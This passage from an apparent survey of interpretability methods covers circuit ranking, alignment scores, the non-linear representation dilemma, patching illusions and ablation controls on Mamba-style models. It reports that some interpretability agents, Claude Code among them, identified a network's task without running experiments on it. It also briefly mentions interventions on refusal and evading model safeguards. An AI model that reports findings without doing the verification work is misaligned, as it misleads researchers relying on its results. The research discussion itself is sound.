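For example, if three parts have scores of 2, 0 and −2, then with k = 1 the constant is about −1.11 and the weights are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With k = 2, the constant is about 1.11 and the weights are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every weight rises as k grows and the order never changes, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones. The team proves that a single training step gives, on average, a form of integrated gradients. Further training can move the ranking from that estimate towards one that works better when many parts change together.

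The team reports that the method came first on the benchmark's public leaderboard, scoring 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is faithfulness averaged across circuit sizes, and higher is better. The whole network scores 1, so a score of 5.6 means the selected parts favoured the right answer far more strongly than the network does. This helps find the parts that support an answer, but a circuit that behaves so differently from the network is a poor description of it.

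The team points out that large circuits dominate this score and that even a random ranking earns about 0.25. They add a measure called compactness, which gives more weight to small circuits that preserve the answer. Their method beat integrated gradients on compactness for some ways of dividing the graph and scored slightly lower for others.

They also applied the method to weights. The two versions of each part come from the same model before and after fine-tuning, and the goal is to find the changed weights that account for a particular behaviour. In an 8-billion-parameter model, restoring 1% of the weights to their earlier values largely removed one trained behaviour, while scores on general tests stayed close to the original. The method works on any division of the network that gradients can pass through, so it could also rank the parts of a recurrent model.

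### What a ranking leaves out

Automated search removes much of the tedious work of trying sites, but it can only rank the parts of a graph that a researcher has already drawn. A search over Mamba's layer outputs could not have identified the short convolution, because the convolution would not have been a node. A ranking also doesn't show what the top-ranked parts compute. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's search on Mamba marked layer 15 as important, but they still could not explain what the layer did.

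*MIB* shows how much the results depend on the explanation. Besides circuits, it tests methods that look for a variable inside a network's activations. DAS did best overall, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than single neurons. On the multiple-choice questions about colours, DAS found the variable "position of the right answer" with 91% to 100% accuracy at each model's best layer.

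For addition, the benchmark's team proposed the algorithm that children learn at school, with a variable for carrying the one. In 17 + 25 = 42, the ones digits add up to 12, so the algorithm carries a one. If that carry is replaced with the one from 30 + 47, which is zero, the answer should become 32. DAS produced this behavior in at most 65% of cases in Llama and 35% in Gemma. The team regards the Gemma result as chance and the Llama result as only a faint sign of success. They suggest that the networks may have no carry variable, or may encode it in a way that no rotation can isolate. The search covered every layer but gave no indication of which algorithm to try instead.

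The usual workflow therefore begins with an existing algorithm. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) takes its algorithms from earlier publications, then searches networks for their variables. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) tries to work without one. Its learner receives a list of interventions and their effects, without labels such as "redundant", and must predict the effects of other interventions. It learns to make these predictions but does not produce an algorithm that a person could read.

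### Asking language models for hypotheses

Researchers have begun to use language models to propose explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 a circuit that human researchers had already found. For each component, the agent looked at attention patterns, wrote new prompts, ran patches and proposed three to five explanations, repeating these steps until it settled on one. It used about 14 tool calls per component.

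The team compared the agent's explanations with published ones on six tasks. A second language model judged which of the published descriptions each explanation matched. The agent designed its own experiments and did fairly well, but on the whole it did not do measurably better than the same model answering once from the results of a fixed set of experiments.

The published explanations were an unreliable test of the agent. When the team asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without running any experiments, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. On a task about tracking objects in boxes, it guessed an algorithm close to the published one. To test how much the agent relied on memory, the team mixed increasing amounts of shuffled data into the experimental results. The agent's accuracy fell clearly once more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled, so it must have used the evidence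 to some extent. The published labels can also be wrong or incomplete. Researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to that token only 42% of the time.

Haklay and colleagues therefore devised a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the network's output, so a good grouping should put interchangeable heads together. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the researchers' grouping scored 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, the agent's averaged 0.03, and random groupings averaged −0.28. The agent's groups contained some real structure, but much less than the researchers' did. The test swaps the matrices that set a head's attention and those that determine what it writes, so another architecture would need its own version.

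#### A test with known answers

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested their agent, HyVE, mostly on 84 small transformers rather than on published circuits. Earlier researchers had trained these transformers to follow short programs, so the right explanation of each component was known. HyVE observes a component, proposes a role for it, then writes and runs a test. If the test refutes the proposal, HyVE tries again, up to three times.

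For instance, one of these networks computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". The agent found that the first layer's MLP had outputs of different sizes for "x" and for other letters, and proposed that the MLP detects "x". It then planned to swap the MLP's activations between the two kinds of token and check whether the network's output changed as if the letter had changed.

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. The best scores were 79% for assigning each component one of five broad roles, 59% for describing its particular job, and 83% for identifying the whole network's task. The description and task scores are better evidence of understanding than the role score, because a component's role may be partly predictable from its type. Of the 163 components, 120 are MLPs and 43 are attention heads. Three of the roles appear to occur only in MLPs and the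 other two only in heads. If so, calling every MLP a "mapper" and every head an "aggregator" would score 64% without any experiment.

The agents were better at proposing explanations than at testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code ran without error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 designed weaker tests, but 93% of its code ran without error. Newer models may write better code, but an unguided agent may also skip the test. On 31 of the tasks, Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. Claude Code identified the task as often as HyVE did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases. In four of the 31, it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. An agent's correct description of what a network does therefore doesn't show that the agent has found out how the network does it.

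Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten components that earlier researchers had linked to adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Human raters judged eight of Claude's ten explanations correct and two partly correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro got one right and seven wrong, mostly because it concluded that components produced the answer when their activations only correlated with it.

Both teams gave their agents the circuit in advance and worked only on transformers. HyVE inspects attention patterns and activations before proposing hypotheses. Without this step, the share of tasks that the Claude version identified fell from 75% to 57%. In an architecture with no attention weights, an agent could still inspect activations, but it would have less evidence and no published circuits of that kind to recall.

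## What does a high alignment score show when nobody knows how the network encodes information?

Researchers usually judge a hypothesis about a network by its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). DAS computes this score with an alignment map that can only rotate or reflect the activations, whereas the theory of causal abstraction allows any bijection, meaning any invertible map. A less restricted map is attractive when the architecture is new, because nobody knows whether the network encodes its variables along straight directions. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a perfect score is uninformative when the map is unrestricted.

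### Any algorithm fits any network

The theorem concerns an algorithm and a network that perform the same task. If the alignment map may be any bijection on each layer's activations, some map makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network, as long as five conditions hold:

1. The inputs are countable, so someone could list them one after another, even if the list never ended. Texts meet this condition, because they are finite strings from a finite vocabulary. So do images of a fixed size.
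2. No layer loses any information about the input. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in a layer.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes that answer the network's top choice. This can fail in language models whose vocabulary is much larger than their activation vectors, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that it seldom does.
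4. The network has room for the algorithm in the right order. Each variable can have its own neuron, variables that the algorithm computes earlier can sit in earlier layers, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interchange interventions, including those that copy a value from a run that already contains a swap.

### How the map does the work

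The proof essentially builds a lookup table. The hierarchical equality task with three possible objects has 81 inputs, which we can number. Each input has its own activation vector because no layer loses information. The map can therefore send the activations for input 17 to the coordinates (17, 17), those for input 40 to (40, 40), and so on. The first coordinate stands for the variable "left", and the second is spare. Either coordinate identifies the input, so a researcher can look up whether its first pair of objects matches.

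Let input 17 be (A, A, B, B) and input 40 be (A, C, B, C). Copying the first coordinate from the run on input 40 into the run on input 17 gives (40, 17). No real input produces this pair, so the map's designer can choose which activation vector it represents. "Left" is false for input 40 and "right" is true for input 17, so the algorithm answers false. Some activation vector makes the network answer false, and the designer assigns that vector to (40, 17). Doing the same for all 81 × 80 = 6,480 mixtures gives an IIA of 100%.

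The same swap should give a different result under the rival algorithm, which stores only the first object. Both inputs begin with A, so moving the first object changes nothing and the answer should stay true. The designer can get this result by assigning (40, 17) a vector that makes the network answer true. Two contradictory algorithms can therefore both score 100% on the same network, because the designer fills in the table to match whichever one is being tested.

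With infinitely many inputs, the construction needs enough room for all the entries. The real inputs produce only countably many activation vectors, and a single coordinate can take uncountably many values, so every vector can have its own label. A network's output probabilities change smoothly with its activations, so an answer that is the clear top choice at one activation vector is also the top choice at every vector close by. This leaves enough vectors for each mixture to have its own. Sutter and colleagues repeat the construction layer by layer, using the spare neurons to carry forward the information about earlier variables that later layers need.

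### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Gradient descent may fail to find a map even when a proof shows that the map exists, so Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The simplest swapped whole neurons, the next was the orthogonal matrix used in DAS, and the most flexible was a reversible residual network (RevNet), a neural network whose every step can be undone exactly. Adding layers or neurons to the RevNet makes the map more complex.

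In one experiment, a small feed-forward network with three layers of 16 neurons learned the hierarchical equality task. Linear maps reproduced the pattern from the original work on distributed alignment search (DAS), in which the two relations are easy to swap in the first layer and much harder to swap in the third. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was close to perfect in every layer. The apparent finding that the network combines the relations early therefore depended on the choice of map. RevNets also reached more than 80% IIA on a network with random weights, where a swap that does nothing would score about 50%.

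The algorithm that stores the first object still scored about 50% with all three kinds of map. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists if the conditions hold, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the reason. They ran 1,280,000 inputs through the trained network, with ten random seeds, and found no two inputs that produced the same activations. The object's identity was probably still there, but very hard to extract. In the first layer, the closest pair of inputs with the same two relations was about 20 times closer together than the closest pair whose relations differed, compared with only about two times closer among the inputs themselves. Training had squeezed together inputs that are equivalent for the task. When the researchers trained the RevNet on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples, which suggests that it had enough capacity to memorise a small table but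 not a large one. Limiting the map's size can therefore still rule out some algorithms, even when the map is highly non-linear.

The second set of experiments used indirect object identification and four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, recording whether the sentence has the form "A and B … A gave to B" or "A and B … B gave to A". The researchers intervened in each model's middle layer with an eight-layer RevNet. The two largest models learned the task and the 31M and 70M models did not, yet IIA was 100% on randomly initialised models of all four sizes. After training, the algorithm could still be aligned with the two smaller models, though less accurately. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the activations of such small models may come to point in nearly the same direction, which makes the information harder for the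 map to reach.

A network can match an algorithm for a task that it cannot do. The theorem requires the network to solve the task because an intervention that changes nothing leaves the network's answer unchanged, even if it is wrong. But a swap between two different inputs usually creates a mixture that no real input produces, and the map can send that mixture to activations that yield the right answer. The test is also fairly easy to pass, because it only compares the probabilities of the two names in the sentence. The middle layer of a random network still contains the sentence in scrambled form. The RevNet can unscramble it, compute the answer, and produce activations that make the remaining layers favour the right name.

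Across training, IIA depended heavily on the choice of map. The 410M model began to learn the task at about step 3,000, but with the eight-layer RevNet, IIA was nearly perfect from the first step to the last. A four-layer RevNet gave almost the same result, apart from a dip at step 1,000. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only later in training. Linear maps approached it only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

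This makes the linear score seem like the trustworthy one, and Sutter and colleagues are inclined to read it that way, though they say they cannot justify this intuition formally. In some cases the linear score was also higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task by itself.

### The dilemma for a new architecture

Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who use only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, but with unrestricted maps they can find an alignment whether or not the network uses the variable. They have no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be.

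For transformers, past successes support the linear restriction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, list studies that found linear structure for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, truthfulness and syntax, mostly in language models. They know of no pretrained large language model in which anyone has shown a causal variable to be non-linear. Some cases are less simple, such as days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix. But a circle lies in a plane, so DAS can still isolate the variable if the researcher lets it swap two dimensions.

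The restriction to linear maps also makes sense for networks without attention, because the connections inside most current designs, including Mamba, are linear. Results on factual recall in Mamba-2.8b fit this view, but results on small GRUs that store a sequence by magnitude do not.

Nobody knows how an unfamiliar architecture encodes information. Suppose a researcher tests a hypothesis on one and gets a low score with linear maps. The network may not use the variable, or it may encode it non-linearly. The researcher then tries a RevNet, which is a non-linear map, and gets a high score. The network may use the variable, or the RevNet may have done the computation itself, since it could have succeeded with any encoding. Restricting the maps to linear ones makes the score meaningful, but it assumes that the network encodes the variable linearly, which the score cannot confirm.

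### Does a fixed-size memory keep the whole input?

The theorem requires that no layer lose information, which may be less certain outside transformers. Sutter and colleagues prove that if a transformer's weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that any two inputs produce the same activations in a layer is zero. The proof ignores rounding and considers a layer's activations at all token positions together, though they conjecture that the same is true of a single position. For trained networks, their evidence is that they found no two inputs with the same activations in small feed-forward networks, and that text embeddings in earlier work revealed almost as much as the text.

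A transformer layer produces more activations for a longer text, but a recurrent state stays the same size. In exact arithmetic, a state of fixed size could still be different for every possible text, since a single real number has enough possible values to label them all. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so a state with 64 entries of 32 bits each can take at most 2²⁰⁴⁸ values. With a vocabulary of 30 tokens, there are more texts than that once the length reaches 418 tokens, so some of those texts must lead to the same state.

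Recurrent networks can also forget long before they reach this limit. If an entry keeps 40% of its old value at each token, a difference between two texts shrinks to about a hundred-millionth of its original size after 20 tokens, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to register next to numbers around 1. Mamba can hold selected information much longer, but it discards other information by design, so the condition is most doubtful for the state inside its layers. Its residual stream has one vector per token, and a proof similar to the one for transformers may well work there, since that proof relies on random weights and on each layer adding its output to the stream.

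If a state does lose information, the theorem no longer fully applies, and a flexible map becomes more informative. Suppose the network reaches the same state for (A, A, B, B) and (A, C, B, C) because the answer to both is true. "Left" is true for the first input and false for the second, so no map can recover it from that state. A low score with a very flexible map would then be evidence that the variable is missing at that site.

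This offers limited reassurance in practice, because patching experiments mostly use short prompts built from a few templates. A state with hundreds or thousands of entries can take a different value for each of these prompts, so a flexible map could still align it with almost any algorithm.

### Testing on new inputs

Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, because building it requires perfect knowledge of the network and its activations. Their theorem does not imply that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

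They tested this on indirect object identification by training the map on one set of names and evaluating it on another, and IIA on the new names was low. The untrained models had also scored perfectly on held-out prompts, but only on prompts of the same kind as those used to train the map. An ordinary held-out set is therefore too weak a test. The new inputs have to differ in a way that the hypothesis covers and a memorised table would not, such as new names, a new price bracket or a different wording. The Alpaca alignments passed tests of this kind with a linear map. Sutter and colleagues do not know why their flexible maps generalised as far as they did.

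Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the general problem of what interventions can establish. If changing a layer's activations makes a language model refuse a request, this shows that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not establish that the intervention has found the model's refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state which interventions they allowed and which explanations the evidence cannot tell apart. For an alignment score, this means reporting the class of maps along with the number, as in "IIA of 0.95 with an orthogonal map" rather than just "IIA of 0.95".

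### Comparing with an untrained network

Another check is to run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the score is just as high, it does not reflect anything the network has learned. In the Alpaca study, this control exposed the weakness of scores without transfer tests. In the Pythia experiments on the 410M model, the eight-layer RevNet scored nearly the same before and after training, so its score is not evidence of what the model learned. The linear map's score rose during training.

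The problem also affects methods other than DAS. Joshi and colleagues note that automatically written descriptions of sparse autoencoder features can score highly even when the underlying structure is random.

But researchers cannot simply subtract an untrained network's score from the trained network's. On the 31M and 70M models, the flexible map did better before training than after. Training can make information easier or harder to reach, so a trained network can score below its random copy. The control's score also depends on how its weights are initialized. A recurrent network that starts out forgetting quickly may score low for that reason alone, making the trained network look better than it should. Random networks can show that a score is worthless, but a score that beats the control still needs a transfer test.

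### Limiting the complexity of the map

Researchers faced a similar choice with probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe may find information that a simple one misses, or it may learn to compute the variable itself. To address this, researchers proposed measuring how well the same probe can memorise arbitrary labels, an idea the CausalGym benchmark has since applied to causal interventions. They also proposed reporting accuracy against complexity, penalising the probe for the length of its description, and training probes without labels. Sutter and colleagues say that none of these proposals settled the debate.

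The same remedies apply to alignment maps, with the same weakness. A researcher can report IIA for maps of increasing complexity. For the 410M Pythia model, the resulting curve would distinguish the fully trained network, which needs only a linear map, from an untrained one, which needs a RevNet with several layers. But the curve does not show how much complexity is too much, and a variable that the network encodes in a complicated way would look the same as one that the map introduced.

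Non-linear maps can be less flexible than a RevNet. For example, the magnitude interventions on the small GRUs used a simple formula. A map this restricted can fail, so its success is evidence about how the network encodes information. But researchers have to guess the form of the encoding first.

### The defence of causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and place it in a philosophical debate about what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that naive answers make carrying out a computation trivial, because someone can always match the states of a system to the steps of a program. David Chalmers replied that the match must also preserve causal relations, with separate parts of the system playing the roles of separate parts of the program. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger triviality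 argument because it applies even to definitions with such causal requirements.

A small circuit for the equality task illustrates the worry. The circuit stores whether the first pair matches but never uses this value, and computes the final answer directly from the four inputs. A change of coordinates can still make it match the usual algorithm. In the new coordinates, "left" is the unused value and "right" is whether the unused value agrees with the final answer. For (A, A, B, B), the unused value and the answer are both true, so "right" is true. If we change "left" to false, keep "right" as true and translate back, the final answer has to become false to agree with the unused value. The algorithm predicts the same output, but the translation compares the two relations, which the circuit never does.

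Geiger and colleagues hold that this circuit runs the algorithm, at least on a minimal definition of running one, because the translation gives a researcher reliable control over the circuit. Many people would deny this, and Geiger and colleagues themselves think the claim is true but explains little. A good explanation should also predict what a system will do on inputs nobody has tried, or after further training. If we say a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing two relations, we should expect the child to manage arrows pointing up and down as well. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or covered only a narrow set of cases.

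On this view, the quality of an alignment depends on whether it uses the network's own representations. If a map assigns codes arbitrarily, there is no reason to expect it to give a new input the right code. As evidence that better alignments help, Geiger and colleagues cite *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on variants of a task, such as a price comparison in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

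This reply keeps causal abstraction from being trivial by adding a requirement that is not in its definition. The requirement also makes unfamiliar networks harder to study, because to make predictions on new inputs, researchers need to know which inputs the network should treat alike. Geiger and colleagues say that the suitable restrictions may differ markedly between kinds of system and between tasks. If so, the success of linear maps on transformers does not show which maps researchers should use on a new architecture.

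## How can an intervention appear to work and still mislead?

Even when the alignment map is only a rotation, a swap can produce the predicted output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Other experiments instead make an important part look as if it does nothing.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the first error on a network with three hidden units that returns its input x unchanged:

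h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The signal runs through h₃. The unit h₁ also holds x, but the output does not depend on it, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. They call h₂ dormant because it is 0 on every input, although changing it would change the output.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying h₃ from the source correctly makes the output 5. Now suppose we swap the diagonal direction (h₁ + h₂)/√2 instead. Its value is 1/√2 in the base and 5/√2 in the source, so the swap adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The patched values are (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This swap gives the predicted output for every pair of inputs without changing h₃. It takes the difference between the inputs from h₁, which does not affect the output, and carries it into h₂, which does.

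This can easily happen in transformers. Each MLP in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden values, which a matrix then reduces to 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space therefore have no effect on anything later, and some of them probably vary with whatever the researcher is looking for.

Makelov and colleagues tested the idea on indirect object identification. At each of two sites, they used DAS to find one direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. The first site was the hidden layer of the MLP in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. The second was the residual stream after layer 8. In the table, removing 100% of the logit difference gives the two names equal logits, and removing more gives the wrong name the higher logit.

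| What the patch copied | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

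Intervening on one direction in the MLP had a far larger effect than intervening on the whole layer that contains it, which is a warning sign that the result may be misleading. Removing the part of that direction that later layers ignore also eliminated most of its effect, while the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect after the same removal.

Dormant pathways may also explain why the best layer for editing a fact often differs from the one patching identifies. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one change to a weight matrix, the kind of edit that ROME makes. Such an edit could succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

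#### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They regard the diagonal direction as a real part of how the network distributes information, since one network can have several correct descriptions. Makelov and colleagues partly agree in the case of the toy network, where rotating the hidden layer makes the diagonal direction the one that carries the signal. But they answer that in a language model, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

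Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects correct directions. The h₃ direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ looks illusory. But this result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, and then the same patch gives 5 and h₃ passes. The diagonal direction passes too, because the network outputs a single number, and removing everything that the output ignores leaves only one direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works, and the comparison between the two GPT-2 sites is better evidence.

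A third objection is that the effect was small. Patching the MLP direction flipped 4.2% of answers in a model that does the task with 91.6% accuracy, and Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find anything. They add that the logit measure can mislead, since lowering the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference but changes no answers. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure because several components often supply one signal, so patching three components that each account for half of the difference would flip the answer. The MLP direction might have misled a researcher looking for partial contributions, but it would not have misled one who required a high IIA.

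Wu and colleagues' strongest argument concerns an experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. This setup can only test the algorithm "return the source's answer", which fits any model that gives answers. Wu and colleagues recommend training DAS on many examples and testing it on others.

The dispute resembles the one about the equality circuit that never uses its stored comparison. The diagonal direction controls the toy network's output, which is enough for steering the network, but it doesn't describe how the network computes its answer on ordinary inputs.

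### Activations that no input produces

In the toy network, h₂ is 0 on every input, so the patched values (3, 2, 1) can only arise from an intervention. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that interventions commonly produce activations that diverge from natural ones. It examines DAS, sparse autoencoders and a method that shifts activations along the difference between two averages. For each, it measures the earth mover's distance between natural and intervened activations, which is the least average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. This distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations, and such divergence occurs even when the interventions change the model's behaviour as predicted.

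Swapping part of a vector breaks up values that normally occur together. Suppose two coordinates are always equal, so that natural inputs produce (1, 1) and (2, 2). Swapping the first coordinate gives (2, 1), which never occurred in training, and later layers' response to it may have little to do with how they process natural inputs. Wu and colleagues' claim that interchange interventions stay within the activations that inputs can produce holds for swapping a whole vector at one site, but not for swapping a subspace of it. Even a whole vector can be unusual in combination with the activations around it, which come from a different input.

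An unnatural value does no harm if nothing later in the network uses it. In the toy network, raising h₁ from 1 to 3 is harmless, but raising h₂ from 0 to 2 changes the answer. A large distance from the network's usual activations is therefore a reason to check how the difference affects later layers. The check needs no knowledge of the architecture, because the network's own activations are the baseline. Researchers can also avoid much of the problem by swapping whole memories between matched prompts, as Kale and colleagues did with recurrent states.

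### Damage that any change would cause

Ablation replaces a component's output with a neutral value, such as its average, and measures how much worse the network performs. Performance may drop because the network lost what the component computed, or because the replacement disturbed the residual stream at a sensitive place, in which case any change of the same size would cause a similar drop.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) separates the effect of removing what a block computed from the effect of making any change of that size. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines Mamba layers with attention layers. Kousar and Zia tested it on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each ablation, they ran a control that made the same change at the same place but with its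 numbers shuffled. If a block outputs (4, 0, 1) and its average output is (1, 1, 1), replacing the output with the average adds (−3, 1, 0) to the residual stream. The control might add (0, −3, 1), which has the same length but is unrelated to what the block computed. They averaged the results over ten shuffles for each block.

The smallest model has 12 such blocks, six of each kind, and the controls did almost as much damage as the real ablations. The difference averaged 0.016 percentage points of accuracy over the blocks, in the direction that would mean their content matters, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. Ablation did significantly more damage than random disturbance in only one block.

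Comparing ablations with a shuffled control changes which blocks look important. Ablating the first attention block of the third stage caused a drop of 1.13 points, more than any other block, so a standard analysis would rank it as the most important in the model. But the shuffled control caused a drop of 1.29 points. That block receives the largest disturbance relative to the residual stream, at a point where the network is easily disturbed. Two other blocks received disturbances about equal in relative size, but one caused a drop of 0.58 points and the other 0.08. Within each stage the attention blocks always come after the Mamba blocks, so the experiment can't show whether the sensitivity comes from attention or from depth.

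The shuffled control can detect an effect of content when there is one. In DeiT-Small and Swin-T, two image classifiers that use only attention, real ablations did up to 4.2 and 1.0 points more damage than shuffled ones. Part of the contrast with MambaVision arises because ablating its blocks does little damage, an average of 0.34 points in the smallest model, compared with 2.10 in DeiT-Small and 1.66 in Swin-T. Relative to that damage, the effect of content in the smallest MambaVision model was about as large as in Swin-T and much smaller than in DeiT-Small.

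Shuffling can create unnatural activations, since it may move a large number into a channel that normally holds small ones. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled change caused a drop of 10.1 points, and the real one a drop of 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second control that keeps every number in its channel and flips random signs. It gave the same overall result on MambaVision. A single shuffle was also not enough, because in the largest model the content of three blocks seemed to matter by 0.12 to 0.14 points after one shuffle but by 0.00 to 0.09 after ten.

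### Parts that cover for each other

MambaVision's blocks matter more than those single-block results suggest, because when one block is missing the others evidently make up for most of the loss. Ablating all six attention blocks of the smallest model together caused a 20.6-point drop, about seven times the sum of the drops from ablating each one separately. Ablating all six Mamba blocks together caused a 3.9-point drop, 3.7 times the sum of the separate drops.

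Several random disturbances together could also do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, so Kousar and Zia shuffled whole groups. They applied the same shuffle to every block in a stage, because changes that point the same way accumulate in the residual stream. These shuffles did 7.8 points of damage in the attention group and 1.8 in the Mamba group. Most of the group damage in attention, and about half of it in Mamba, therefore came from losing what the blocks had computed. Tests on pairs of blocks were less informative, because for three of the four most strongly interacting pairs, the shuffled changes did nearly as much extra damage as the real ones.

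The same thing happened with selectivity, Mamba's ability to decide from the current input what to keep. Kousar and Zia froze the quantities that make a layer selective at reference values. Freezing them in one layer caused a drop of at most 0.23 points, which suggests that the model hardly uses selectivity. But freezing them in all the Mamba layers, while keeping a fixed profile over image positions, removed 20% to 32% of what those layers contribute, depending on model size.

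A small effect could also mean that the freezing didn't work as intended. To check, the researchers applied the same code to Mamba-130m, a language model, on a task that requires selectivity, in which the second half of a random sequence repeats the first. The model copied 19% of tokens correctly before the intervention. For two of the selective quantities, freezing either one reduced this to zero.

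Language models compensate too, as the backup name movers in GPT-2 small show. The opposite error is to credit a component that only passes information on. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish such components from those that help to produce a behaviour, when a model exists in a base version and a fine-tuned one. The method copies a component's weights, instead of its activations, from the fine-tuned model into the base model. If this recovers the new behaviour, the component's own parameters help to produce it. On instruction following, the components that met this test were mostly in early layers, while attention heads in the middle layers gathered and routed their signals. The method needs two models with the same architecture, and few researchers will have such a pair for a new design.

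### More than one valid explanation

The theorem on unrestricted maps implies that many algorithms can fit one network if the alignment map is flexible enough. Circuits are not unique either, even though they involve no alignment map. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* trained feed-forward networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also aligned with one network, and one algorithm aligned with different subspaces of it. All of these explanations passed the field's usual tests, so a researcher who found one would have had no reason to look for others.

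#### The state sink in Mamba-2

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, looked for this problem in trained state space models. Transformers tend to put a great deal of attention on the first token of a text, a pattern called the attention sink. Mamba has a counterpart, the state sink, in which the step size is unusually large at boundary tokens such as the start-of-text marker or a newline. The step size controls how strongly a token overwrites the state. In Mamba-2, each group of channels shares one step size and is called a head, although it does not use attention.

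One search selected the heads whose step size rose at the beginning marker but not at other kinds of boundary. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, it found 254 heads, about 5% of the total. A second search picked the most strongly activated heads. The two sets shared only 13 heads.

Jiang and Zhang silenced each set and measured how much the model's loss rose, in nats, compared with silencing 30 random sets of the same size. A rise of one nat means the probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 2.7. They scored two kinds of prediction, the first eight tokens after the beginning marker and new lines. To see whether the shared heads explained the whole effect, they also silenced each set with those heads left active.

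| Model and prediction | First set | Second set | First set without shared heads | Second set without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, after the beginning | +0.81 | +3.22 | −1.11 | +2.01 |
| 1.3B, new lines | +1.76 | +8.24 | −1.29 | +3.53 |
| 2.7B, after the beginning | +1.70 | +2.40 | +0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, new lines | +6.79 | +7.34 | +6.58 | +1.68 |

Each full set did more damage than random sets, so either search alone would have seemed to find the circuit. In every row, at least one set still did significant damage without the shared heads, though not always the same one. The shared heads also mattered a great deal. In the third row they accounted for the second set's whole effect, so the two sets are less independent than their small overlap suggests.

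Both searches also selected heads by the wrong quantity, their step size. Altering the first set's step sizes changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The step-size change was mild, because it left the learned default in place.

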